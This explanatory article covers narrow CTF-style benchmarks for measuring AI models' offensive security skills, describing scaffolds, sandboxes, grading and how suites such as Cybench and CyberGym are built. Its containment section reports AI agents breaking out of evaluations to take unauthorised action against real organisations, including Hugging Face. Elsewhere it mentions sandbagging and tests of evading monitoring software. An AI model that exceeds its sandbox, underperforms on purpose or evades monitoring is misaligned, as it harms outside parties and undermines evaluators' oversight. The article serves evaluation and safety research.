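# Narrow task benchmarks as measures of AI models' offensive security capability

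## What is a narrow security task, and what does a model do in one?

A narrow security task is a small test of how well an AI model can attack a computer system. The tester sets one objective, a fixed target and limits on what the model may do, and a program checks the result. AI developers, government institutes and outside researchers run models through dozens or hundreds of these tasks and count the successes. The models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They can write code, run it and act on the output, and attackers can use those skills as readily as defenders can.

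Much of the public record comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has evaluated advanced models since November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI calls one of its collections of tests the "narrow cyber suite". AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that each task requires a model to identify and exploit weaknesses in a target system inside a self-contained setup. It acknowledges that the tasks cover only some of the abilities needed for a real attack.

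### Vulnerabilities, exploits and flags

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that weakens its security. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen definitions, ranging from a programming mistake to a weakness in an organisation's procedures. Narrow tasks mostly involve vulnerabilities in software.

An exploit is a working way of using a vulnerability. A model may know that a vulnerability exists without being able to exploit it, so testers can measure the two abilities separately. In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI together assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. In one of them, the testers gave each model the vulnerability and measured only whether it could build a complete exploit.

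Most narrow tasks borrow their format from capture the flag (CTF), a type of security contest. The designer builds a system with a deliberate flaw and hides a string of text, the flag, behind it. A player who exploits the flaw can read the flag and submits it as proof. Anthropic notes that these contests range from beginner events for high school students to expert competitions. The format appeals to people testing AI because answers are easy to grade. AISI pointed out in May 2024 that a challenge's flag is the same every time someone solves it, so a program can check the answer without an expert reading it.

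CTF tasks fall into customary categories. Inspect Evals' *Cybench*, the documentation for one public set of tasks, lists five and adds a miscellaneous heading for the rest:

- Web security: flaws in websites and in the servers behind them.
- Cryptography: mistakes in the schemes that scramble data to keep it secret.
- Reverse engineering: working out what a finished program does without its source code.
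- Binary exploitation, which players call "pwn": errors in compiled programs that let an outsider take control of them.
- Forensics: recovering information from traces such as log files, disk copies or recordings of network traffic.

A model can do fairly well in one category of task and very badly in another. In AISI's 2024 tests, the models struggled most with cryptography overall. On problems aimed at university students, they could sometimes reverse engineer a file but made no progress on anything else.

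### The agent, its budget and its sandbox

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, the tester wraps it in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model standing instructions, passes its commands to real tools, returns the output and keeps a memory of earlier steps. A model that uses tools in repeated steps like this is called an agent. The scaffold in AISI's 2024 tests included a Python interpreter, a command line and a way to edit files. For the harder challenges, AISI switched to a scaffold that also included the specialist software human CTF players use.

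The choice of scaffold affects the score. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes two weeks of concentrated work on a scaffold with the underlying model unchanged. The success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent reached its objective, rose by nearly ten percentage points on a set of cyber tasks. The improved scaffold also reached 25% success with about 13% of the text allowance the original needed. A score therefore describes a model and a scaffold together, although headlines tend to name only the model.

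That text allowance is the token budget. Models read and write in tokens, chunks of text that average somewhat less than an English word, and the budget caps how many a model may use in one attempt. It is the closest thing these tests have to a time limit, and testers treat it as a measure of the effort allowed. When AISI tracks models over time, it limits them to 2.5 million tokens per task on its narrow suite. It describes this limit as relatively low and accepts that it understates what the newest models can do, so that results stay comparable from year to year. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, reports runs of up to 50 million tokens on harder CTF tasks. A recorded failure therefore means that the model failed within its budget, and it might well succeed with a larger one.

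All of this takes place in a sandbox, a closed test environment. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a setup in which the testing software runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it at the model's request, so any damage the agent does should stay inside. AISI classifies isolation by which tools the model may use, how well the setup keeps the agent from escaping onto the host machine, and how much of the outside network the agent can reach. When AISI published the toolkit in August 2025, its main worry was that agents would damage infrastructure by accident.

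Calling a test environment "closed" describes what the tester intends, and the tester has to keep checking that it is true. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. On October 1 it published the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

### One attempt, from the tester's side

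Before a model attempts the task, the tester builds the target, plants the flag and confirms that the flag can be reached from the starting point, because failure on an impossible task gives no information about the model. AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, a free software package for building these tests, encourages this check and reduces the setup to two configuration files, one for the task and one for the machines it needs.

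Then the attempt starts. The model receives a written objective, for instance to recover the flag held on a particular server. It receives a scope, meaning the machines and files it may touch, along with any starter files and a description of its tools. Cybench, a benchmark from 2024, lays out the cycle that follows:

1. The model writes a response that contains an action, such as a command to run.
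2. The scaffold runs the command in the sandbox.
3. Whatever comes back, be it an error message or a page of output, counts as an observation, and the scaffold adds it to the agent's memory.
4. The model reads the enlarged memory and chooses its next action.

The cycle may repeat a few times or several hundred. It ends when the model submits a final answer or runs out of tokens. A program compares the submitted string with the answer key, and the attempt succeeds only if they match.

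This yes-or-no verdict is crude. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about how the institute builds its tests, Mahmoud Ghanem (2025) complains that it makes progress hard to see, because an agent that stalled one step short of the flag gets the same mark as one that never got going. AISI therefore also looks at the log of the attempt. Sometimes a person reads it, sometimes another program summarises where the agent got stuck, and sometimes the testers divide the task into checkpoints in advance and score each one. Results also vary by chance, and a model may capture a flag on one attempt and miss it on the next with nothing changed. For most of the results in its 2025 trends report, AISI ran every task ten times per model.

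### Questions, narrow tasks and ranges

The quickest way to find out what a model knows about security is to ask it. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain how AISI runs such tests across its subjects. The model answers hundreds of open-ended questions, typically in 100 to 400 words each, and a second language model grades the answers against written guidance. They call the method the broadest and fastest in AISI's collection, but say a full assessment would always combine it with others.

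One reason for that caution is that models can memorize answers. If a question and its answer are in a model's training data, a correct reply shows little more than recall. Newly written questions reduce this problem, but even these can't show whether a model that explains a type of flaw well can find an instance of it in a running system.

A narrow task closes that gap because the model has to carry out the work, but it leaves out the surrounding conditions. AISI observed in an April 2026 post that even expert-level CTF tasks test specific skills in isolation. According to Ghanem, the targets are nearly always Linux servers, there are few of them, and each can usually reach all the others. False trails are rare, and so is any monitoring that might catch an intruder. Ghanem regards most of these as habits of CTF designers that a determined designer could break while keeping the format, but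 AISI mostly chose to build something other than CTFs.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack takes many linked steps across several machines. The AISI paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two ranges, a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI estimates that the corporate attack would take a human about 20 hours, and it allows models up to 100 million tokens for it, forty times the limit in its narrow suite. In a range, information from one machine may become useful only much later, on another, and the agent has to notice when a line of attack isn't working and backtrack.

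In a range, unlike in a narrow task, the steps depend on one another and nobody tells the agent which to take next. Ranges can also use flags, and one of AISI's earlier ranges used nine as milestones.

### From chat to ranges, 2023 to 2026

In AISI's simplified account, its testing moved from chat-based probing to CTF challenges and then to multi-step attack simulations. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes an early cyber study that the government carried out with the security firm Trail of Bits before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Specialists divided a cyber-attack into discrete tasks and scored a language model's performance on each against that of experts. They concluded that the models of the day might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. The scores were based on the specialists' judgement, and the study did not include a comparison with people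 working without a model, so it could not measure how much the model helped.

Ghanem recalls that graded questions were the usual format in 2023, but AISI's cyber team largely skipped them in favour of automated tasks. Developers often gave the institute access to a new model for only a short time before release, and automated tasks yielded the most information in that time. The team first commissioned its own CTF challenges and later adapted public ones. Hundreds of human players had already tried the public challenges, so the team could compare models with people, but those players had also posted solutions online. Experts also continued to work through hard tasks in conversation with the models, offering hints to see how much help the models needed to solve them.

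AISI published its first CTF results in May 2024. It tested publicly available models on 83 problems for high school students, 12 for university students and 10 private ones that it had written to be sure no model had seen them. The best models solved more than half of the high school problems and very few of the university ones. On tasks AISI calls apprentice-level, which require less than a year of experience, models succeeded less than 9% of the time in late 2023 and about half the time in 2025. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task, which typically requires ten years of human experience, for the first time. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks.

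According to Ghanem's February 2025 talk, AISI was already moving most of its commissioning from CTF challenges to ranges, and others later did the same. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that several groups and companies were developing tests of offensive skill in more realistic settings because models had outpaced isolated, staged tests. Narrow tasks are still used, however. When AISI estimated in May 2026 how quickly models were improving at cyber-attack, it used the narrow suite, which had many tasks with human completion times, while it had only two ranges.

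## Why test narrow objectives instead of open-ended attacks?

An open-ended test would more closely resemble the attacks people worry about. A tester could point an agent at a realistic company network, or at software that people use, give it a broad goal and see how far it gets. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for more tests of roughly this kind in all fields, not only security. Their "open-world evaluations" are long, messy, real-world tasks that testers run only a few times and assess by closely reading what the agent did. They also acknowledge what such tests give up, and these drawbacks explain much of why testers still rely on narrow tasks.

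### Grading, repetition and comparison

Open-ended work usually lacks a simple test of success, such as capturing a flag, so an expert has to judge the result. According to Kapoor and colleagues, logs from long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and no single pass through them is certain to catch everything important. But reviewers do notice partial successes, fragile workarounds and cheating that an automatic check would miss.

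Measuring how often a model succeeds requires many attempts under the same conditions. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) notes that a testbed made up of many small, separate test cases can yield a success rate. Professional penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a client's systems, offer no ready-made alternative, because some fields lack standards for them or practitioners ignore the standards that exist. The well-known frameworks list the phases of an attack, such as reconnaissance and delivery, but don't specify the concrete attacks.

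Vulnerabilities that models find in the wild are even harder to use as measurements. Irregular, which tests models for developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, says in *FrontierCyber* that such results depend on the choice of system, the timing, the tools, the operator's set-up and luck. Once someone discloses a flaw, it can't serve as a clean test of the next model.

Fixed tasks and limits let a tester compare two models, or this year's models with last year's. Irregular has done this with what it calls atomic tasks, each a focused problem in one main area of security. On the hardest tier, Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports scores near zero until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn. Kapoor and colleagues concede that open-world tests can't cleanly rank models, because the variation between runs may be larger than the difference between agents.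 If the agent can use the internet, the test also changes over time, because an agent tested a year later has more to look up.

Fixed tests, however, become less useful over time. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a task precise enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough to train on, so a model may improve at the test without gaining the ability it is meant to measure. And when the best models solve nearly every task, the test can no longer distinguish between them.

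### Cost, single skills and human timings

Narrow tasks are cheap enough to run by the hundred. Kapoor and colleagues give two examples of what open-ended tasks cost. An Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents built a C compiler cost about $20,000. Their own experiment, in which an agent wrote an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store, cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that went on development, and the rest went on checking whether Apple had finished its review. Such waiting is part of working in the real world, but a sandbox leaves it out.

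Low cost per attempt is an advantage only if the tester still gives the model enough tokens to show what it can do.

Narrow tasks also let a tester see where a model is weak. When an agent fails halfway through a long attack, the tester has to work out which skill it lacked. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an atomic suite with three parts: attacks on simulated networks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evasion, which means doing a job without alerting monitoring software. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on the first two parts. On evasion it averaged 52%, one point more than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A single score for a whole attack would not have shown this weakness, which is useful to know for a defender deciding how much to trust detection tools.

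Finally, testers can time people on short tasks. Those times put human and machine performance on one scale, and AISI uses them to estimate the difficulty at which a model's success rate falls below 50%. A full offensive operation can take an expert weeks or months, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, and few testers could pay several experts to carry out dozens of them.

### Containment

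Narrow tasks seem safer to run because a small target that needs nothing from outside should be easier to seal off than a real system. Events in July 2026 weakened this argument. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions against outside parties in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber range exercise. In the same month, during an internal benchmark of cyber skills, OpenAI's models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

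Narrowing what the tester asks for does not by itself limit what the agent does. OpenAI (2026) described its models as going to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal". OpenAI had meant its environment to be highly isolated, whereas AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic later identified four incidents in which its own models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, one of them as early as January.

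AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By October 1, it had tightened its controls on internet access and introduced real-time monitoring, and could resume most of its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Both narrow and open-ended tasks need these precautions.

### Why knowledge questions were not enough

Multiple-choice questions share most of the advantages of narrow tasks and cost even less, but testers moved beyond them because correct answers turned out to predict practical skill poorly. To measure both knowledge and practical skill, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues at the Spanish firm Alias Robotics combined existing and new tests in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025). Its more than 10,000 items cover security knowledge, CTF tasks, cyber ranges, attack-and-defence contests and the handling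 of private data. The researchers concluded that a model's knowledge of security does not imply an ability to attack or defend.

Four of their models have scores on both question sets and both of the general CTF sets:

| Model | CyberMetric (questions) | SecEval (questions) | Base (easier CTF tasks) | Cybench (harder CTF tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 89% | 72% | 67% | 31% |
| alias0 | 88% | 78% | 67% | 14% |
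| GPT-5 | 87% | 70% | 58% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 71% | 45% | 10% |

The fall from almost 90% to 31% or less doesn't prove much by itself, because the questions may be easier than the tasks. The comparison between models is better evidence. The four models scored within two points of each other on CyberMetric, but the best of them solved three times as many Cybench tasks as the worst. Alias0 scored highest on SecEval but solved half as many Cybench tasks as GPT-5, which scored lowest on SecEval. Using the question scores to pick the most capable attacker would therefore have been no better than guessing. However, four models is a small sample, and two of them, alias0 and alias1, are the firm's own.

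In the attack-and-defence contests, two teams of agents each defend their own vulnerable machine while attacking the other's for 20 minutes. GPT-5 won 40% of its matches, alias1 25% and Claude Sonnet 4 20%. These win rates aren't comparable with the roughly 70% that models score on knowledge tests, because a win rate depends on the opponent and one side's win is the other's loss. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues nevertheless compare them and call the difference a substantial degradation. The robotics tasks are better evidence of a gap between knowledge and practical skill. Alias1 answered 89% of the CyberMetric questions correctly but solved only 6 of the 27 robotics tasks.

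### The inability argument

A narrow task can be informative even if it looks nothing like a real attack. If an attack requires several skills and a model lacks one of them, the model can't carry out the attack, however good it is at the rest. This is the inability argument. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) observed that developers were relying mainly on arguments of this type at the time when they said their systems could not cause catastrophic harm.

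Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work the argument out for cyber-attacks. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Industries such as nuclear energy and aviation already use them. In the cyber version, the developer proceeds as follows:

1. It describes a way the model could cause harm, naming the attacker, the method and the target. One example is a person without technical expertise who, with the model's help, finds and exploits vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer begins with the scenarios that demand the least skill, on the reasoning that a model that is no help with those is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere.
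2. It chooses proxy tasks, meaning tests whose results go along with the ability in question. The template uses two sets of CTF challenges, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. The developer sets a threshold for each, based on how well people at different levels of skill perform.
3. It runs the tests and shows that the model's performance stays below the threshold.

The conclusion holds only if the tasks cover the components that the attack requires. An attacker may work around a skill the model lacks, or supply that skill and leave the rest to the model. Goemans and colleagues therefore consider experiments in which people work alongside the model, as well as tests of agents acting alone, although they call the experiments with people expensive and methodologically challenging. They add that coverage may also fail because governments may keep some methods of attack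 secret, and because developers eager to release a model have an incentive to choose tasks it does badly. Nobody can list the components of an entirely new kind of attack in advance, so for those attacks the template relies on monitoring after release.

The argument also depends on the tester having seen the best the model can do. A failure caused by clumsy instructions, missing tools or a small budget is not evidence that the model lacks the ability. For scenarios with sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving the instructions, tools and scaffold, and to train the model further on suitable examples, until more effort brings little gain. A government with a private collection of vulnerabilities to train on might still get better results, so they recommend a cautious threshold that leaves a margin for improvements the tester missed. They also consider sandbagging,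 in which a model deliberately underperforms, but in 2024 they thought existing models were very unlikely to be capable of it.

The second premise is more fragile than the first because it can become false after the test. For example, AISI's two weeks of scaffold work could have brought an unchanged model past a threshold it had missed before the work began.

### What success shows

A model that completes every component task may still be unable to carry out a full attack. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats success on such tasks as a firm lower bound on ability, but adds that nobody can say with confidence how far a skill shown in one setting carries over to another. A long attack also requires abilities that no component task measures. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* lists several, including coordinating the steps, choosing correctly where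 the path branches, keeping to constraints and recovering when the state of the system is not what the agent expected.

On the atomic suite, Irregular recorded average success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of 94% in simulated network attacks and 85% in vulnerability research and exploitation. The model averaged 27% on CyScenarioBench, where it had to carry a multi-stage operation through to the end, and solved 34 of 226 challenges on FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in both atomic categories, but 59% on CyScenarioBench, and solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges. The suites differ in difficulty as well as length, so the need to combine skills may account for only part of the drop. Even so, the atomic scores would have been a very poor forecast of performance on the other two suites.

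A developer whose model passes the component tasks can therefore no longer argue that the model is unable to do harm, even though passing doesn't show that the model is dangerous. The developer has to argue for safety on other grounds. Goemans and colleagues mention arguing that safeguards would stop the model from doing harm, or that the model would consistently behave well even though it could do harm.

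### Useful but insufficient

Irregular builds narrow tasks but also argues against relying on them. Its paper *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* calls task-based tests "very useful" but "insufficient to capture real world attacks", which require an attacker to chain many tasks together against increasingly well-defended targets. As evidence, the company said recent models had mostly saturated its existing tasks, including those it rated hard, while no model it had tested had solved its new scenarios. Irregular has an interest in this conclusion because it supplies scenario tests to developers, but its later results support it.

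GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios in CyScenarioBench, which suggests that scenarios will not stay hard for long.

However, more open tests cost more and are harder to interpret. If an agent succeeds once under favourable conditions, the tester learns that success is possible but little about how a typical attempt would go. If a person helped the agent past an obstacle, it may be unclear how much of the success was the agent's own. Kapoor and colleagues accept both points and present open-world tests as a complement to benchmarks. They also argue persuasively that large samples are necessary only for measuring a model's average performance, whereas someone who wants early warning needs to know the best it can do.

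Testers have since developed tests that fall between the two. In FrontierCyber, every run starts from the same configuration of a real system and has the same objective, but Irregular plants no vulnerability and prescribes no route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a similar test on a simulated network, which has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier corporate range and no deliberately planted way in. The two models in the title solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

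Both tests are repeatable and allow comparison between models because they fix the starting point and objective, which doesn't require a planted flaw. But without a planted flaw, the tester has no advance proof that the task is possible. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of the challenges that FrontierCyber classes as Elite. The score alone can't show whether the models were too weak or some of those systems had no flaw that would meet the objective.

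## How is a benchmark of narrow tasks built?

Benchmark builders have to decide which skills to test, where to get the tasks, how to rate their difficulty, how to recognise success and how much to publish. They also have to confirm that each task has a solution. Teams have made these choices very differently, so two scores labelled "cyber capability" may have little in common.

### Which skills to test

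One way to choose tasks is to start from real attacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from an association of AI developers, recommends that companies write out the kill chain, the sequence of steps an attacker must take to prepare and carry out an attack. A tester can then write tasks for the steps that matter most.

Most early builders saved work by collecting existing CTF challenges, so they inherited whatever mix of skills the contest organisers had chosen. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) takes 200 challenges from a contest that New York University runs. Cryptography accounts for 52 of them and reverse engineering for 51, but web security for only 19 and forensics for 15. Cybench is even more uneven. Of its 40 tasks, 15 are cryptography and two are binary exploitation, according to the list in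 a joint British and American test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (NIST, 2024). A model's average on Cybench therefore depends heavily on its skill at cryptography and very little on its ability to take control of a compiled program.

In *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, Anurin, Ng and colleagues (2024) aimed to cover the whole range of offensive skills. They worked from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK sorts behaviour by tactic, the attacker's immediate goal, such as getting into a network or moving data out of it. Under each tactic it lists techniques, the ways attackers have pursued that goal. The April 2024 version, which they used, has 14 tactics and 202 techniques, many of which divide into sub-techniques. The team wrote 15 new challenges, each based on a technique and filed under the matching tactic.

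A map like this makes gaps easy to see, including those in 3CB. The paper describes the challenges as covering every tactic but lists none for resource development, the stage at which an attacker acquires servers, accounts and tools. Privilege escalation and defence evasion have two challenges each, and the other eleven tactics have one each. Even if every challenge tests a different technique, the set covers only about 7% of the catalogue's techniques. Anurin and colleagues call the set a sample and invite others to extend it.

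ATT&CK can also be used to classify tasks in benchmarks whose builders never used it. *CRAKEN*, a 2025 paper about an agent for solving CTF challenges, counts the NYU tasks by ATT&CK technique. It lists 36 tasks that involve exploiting flaws in software that runs on a user's machine, 24 that involve hijacking a program's flow of execution, and 11 that involve brute force, which means guessing passwords or keys in bulk. By this count, much of the benchmark tests the ability to break individual programs, which makes it narrower than its six contest categories suggest.

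A task can also test less than its entry on the map suggests. 3CB's challenge for initial access is a phishing exercise, in which an attacker has to get someone to open a link. The simulated victim opens every link it receives, so the model doesn't have to persuade anyone. In the 2024 joint test, AISI listed social engineering (manipulating people), knowledge of critical infrastructure and the development of malicious code among the skills its suite did not assess. It thought that studies with human participants might suit some of these better than automated tasks. Its American partner wanted tests of moving through a network and evading detection.

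Even a benchmark whose tasks covered all of ATT&CK would not measure how dangerous a model is. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) mapped a year of real attacks that used AI onto ATT&CK. They report that the results challenge the assumption that the range of techniques an attacker uses shows how much risk they pose. They studied human attackers with AI tools, but the finding is a reason to use a benchmark's coverage to check for blind spots and not as a score.

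### Where the tasks come from

**Competitions.** A CTF challenge already has a target and a flag, and people have tried to solve it. *InterCode* (2023) was the first to turn such challenges into an interactive test for language models. Its CTF set has 100 tasks from picoCTF, a contest for high school students that Carnegie Mellon University organises. Each task consists of an instruction, some files and a hidden flag, and the people who assembled the set took an average of three and a half minutes to solve one. The tasks are now too easy to be a useful test of the strongest models, but researchers still use them with weaker ones. In September 2026, *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* used the set to test small models that run on a local machine.

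Shao and colleagues moved up to university-level tasks, taking their 200 from the qualifying rounds and finals of the annual CSAW contest from 2017 to 2023. The contest's preliminary round attracts more than 3,000 students and professionals.

For Cybench, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) wanted professional-level tasks that models were unlikely to have seen in training. They took 40 from four contests held between 2022 and 2024: HackTheBox's Cyber Apocalypse, SekaiCTF, GlacierCTF and HKCert. A single contest produces only a few new challenges a year, so using four gave them a larger choice of recent ones. Nearly half of the tasks came out after December 2023, when the training data ended for all but one of the models they tested.

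**Past flaws in real software.** A benchmark can use flaws that developers made by accident in ordinary software, which sit in far more code than flaws invented for contests. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 such flaws from 188 open-source projects. They come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has been testing open-source programs since 2016. OSS-Fuzz feeds each program random inputs, a method known as fuzzing. When an input exposes a vulnerability, the service saves the input, notifies the developers and keeps checking until they have fixed the problem. Each record therefore contains a real flaw, proof that it exists and a fix. These records let the Berkeley team automate most of the work of building the benchmark, which is why CyberGym was more than seven times larger than any earlier benchmark in the team's comparison.

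In the main version of the task, the agent receives a short description of the flaw, the program's source code from before the fix, and a working copy of the program. The source code may contain thousands of files and millions of lines. The agent must produce a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the described flaw. It can submit an attempt, see how the program responds and try again. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report.

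CyberGym's reliance on OSS-Fuzz also limits its coverage to errors in how programs handle memory, mostly in software written in C and C++. Wang and colleagues defend the choice by citing reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla in which such errors make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities. But a model could do very well on CyberGym and still be poor at attacking websites, which are a large part of what real attackers target.

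Making a program crash is also far from taking it over. ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon benchmark that features in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), tests more of the steps in between. It has 41 tasks, each based on a recent flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Testers record how far the model gets through a series of milestones, from early ones such as reproducing a crash to the last, running any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 scored 32% but did not reach the last milestone on any task.

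*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extends CyberGym towards defence. It covers 920 vulnerabilities in 139 projects and tests whether an agent can discover a flaw, produce a proof of concept and then write the patch.

**Purpose-built tasks.** An organisation that writes its own tasks can choose a skill first and build the target around it. In 2024 AISI sorted its tasks, many of which it had written itself, into domains such as vulnerability discovery, vulnerability exploitation, network operations, and the planning and execution of attacks. Nearly every task that tested work inside an operating system also required skills from another domain, so AISI found it difficult to draw conclusions about operating system skills alone. It expected the overlap between domains to grow as tasks became more complex.

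Writing tasks by hand also keeps a suite small. One AISI analysis of how many tokens models need used 78 of its CTF tasks, about a twentieth of CyberGym's total. Each faulty or unusual task affects the result more in a smaller suite.

### How hard is each task?

Contest organisers usually give harder challenges more points. The NYU tasks carry between 1 and 500 points, which the challenge writers assign from experience. Such ratings don't transfer well between contests. Zhang and colleagues judged one of the NYU tasks with the highest rating to be about as hard as a task in their own benchmark, Cybench, that a human team had solved in 45 minutes, and many other Cybench tasks took longer.

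Zhang and colleagues used that kind of evidence for the whole benchmark, rating each task by its first solve time, the time that passed in the original contest before any team solved it. The times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Eleven of the 40 tasks took 11 minutes or less, and twelve took two hours or more. First solve time was also a good guide to which tasks were hard for models. In the original 2024 tests, no model working without hints solved a task with a first solve time above 11 minutes, although most attempts at the quicker tasks succeeded.

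First solve time has an advantage over points because it records an actual event, but it is still a rough measure. It describes the fastest team, which may be far quicker than a typical professional. It also counts time on the contest clock, so it may include hours that team spent on other challenges. The American testers in the joint exercise warned that times from different contests may not be directly comparable, because team sizes differ between the four contests and one contest counts only the top eight teams.

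CyberGym's builders had no contest results to draw on. They vary the difficulty by changing how much the agent knows about the same flaw:

- **Level 0:** the source code alone. The agent has to look for a vulnerability without knowing what is there.
- **Level 1:** the code and a written description of the flaw. This is the main test.
- **Level 2:** a record of where in the program the crash occurs, in addition to the description.
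- **Level 3:** all of the above, plus the developers' fix. This resembles the period after a company has released a patch and before all its customers have installed it.

If an agent fails a task at level 1 but succeeds at level 2, it probably had trouble locating the flaw. The levels don't rank different flaws by difficulty, since a level 1 task in a small program may be far easier than a level 1 task in a large one.

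AISI rates its tasks on four levels, according to the kind of person who could do them. As defined in the 2024 joint test, a technical non-expert is someone like a software engineer with little or no knowledge of security, an apprentice has one to three years of professional experience, a practitioner has three to ten, and an expert is a veteran with deep knowledge of several fields. The person who wrote or adapted a task proposed its rating, and a researcher at AISI adjusted the ratings to make them consistent. A single task could have several ratings, for instance apprentice for finding the flaw and technical non-expert for carrying out the attack.

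The labels are easy for ministers and officials to understand, but they rest on judgement and have changed over time. In its December 2025 trends report, AISI describes apprentice-level work as needing less than a year of experience. Readers comparing apprentice-level results from 2024 and 2025 can't assume that the term means the same thing in both. The 2024 scale also had two levels above expert, for the abilities of moderately resourced and well-resourced states, but AISI had no tasks for either.

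AISI has since added a more objective measure, the time a task takes a human expert. By May 2026 it had timed experts on more than a third of the narrow suite and had expert estimates for the rest. The evidence is weakest for the hardest tasks. AISI says that only six take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and it has timed few people on any of the six. These tasks matter most for the newest models, because those models solve nearly all the easier ones.

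### How does the tester recognise success?

The builder of a CTF task has to keep the flag from the agent until the agent solves the task. In Cybench, the agent often receives a copy of the target's files that contains a dummy flag, and the real flag exists only on the server the agent has to attack. In the NYU set, the file that describes a task also contains the flag, so the testing software gives the model everything in the file except the flag.

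Benchmark designers also have to decide how lenient the scoring should be. Cybench's checker gives credit if the flag appears anywhere in the output of the agent's commands, even if the agent doesn't identify it. In the 2024 joint test, AISI found that its agent had sometimes recovered a flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous. AISI staff reviewed the submissions, counted these as correct and rewrote the instructions.

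To make the yes-or-no verdict less crude, Zhang and colleagues divided every Cybench task into subtasks. A subtask is a question with a short answer, such as the name of the file that contains the flaw. The agent works through the questions in order, with one answer allowed for each, and the last question always asks for the flag. This produces three results:

- unguided performance, which is whether the agent captures the flag without seeing the subtasks;
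- subtask-guided performance, which is whether it captures the flag after working through them;
- subtask performance, which is the share of the questions it answers correctly.

Subtask scores can distinguish models that capture the same share of flags. In the 2024 tests, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1-preview each captured 10% of the flags unguided, but o1-preview answered 47% of the subtasks and Claude 3 Opus 37%. But the subtask questions lead the agent along the route the builder had in mind, so an agent that would have found another way in gets no credit for it in this mode.

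CyberGym uses crashes instead of flags to check whether an agent has succeeded. The builders compile each program with sanitizers, which are checks that stop the program and print a report when it mishandles memory. The tester then runs the agent's input on the versions from before and after the flaw was fixed. The input must crash the earlier version but not the later one, because a crash that still happens after the fix must have another cause. To build the two versions, the builders had to find the exact change that removed each flaw, so they searched the changes that developers had made on the day of the fix.

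Under this rule, a real discovery can count as a failure. If the agent finds a different vulnerability that the fix leaves in place, its input crashes both versions and gets no credit. Wang and colleagues examined such cases and found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities and a number of incomplete fixes. The rule is right for measuring a stated objective, but it means CyberGym scores exclude some of the findings an attacker would most want.

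### Can anyone solve it?

Old challenges can stop working because the software they depend on may have changed, or because files went missing when organisers tidied their archives. Shao and colleagues started with 568 challenges and validated 200, checking by hand that each one still worked and that the model could reach any server it needed. Zhang and colleagues automated this work by writing a solution script for every Cybench task. The scripts run as part of the project's routine software checks, which should reveal any change that makes a task unsolvable.

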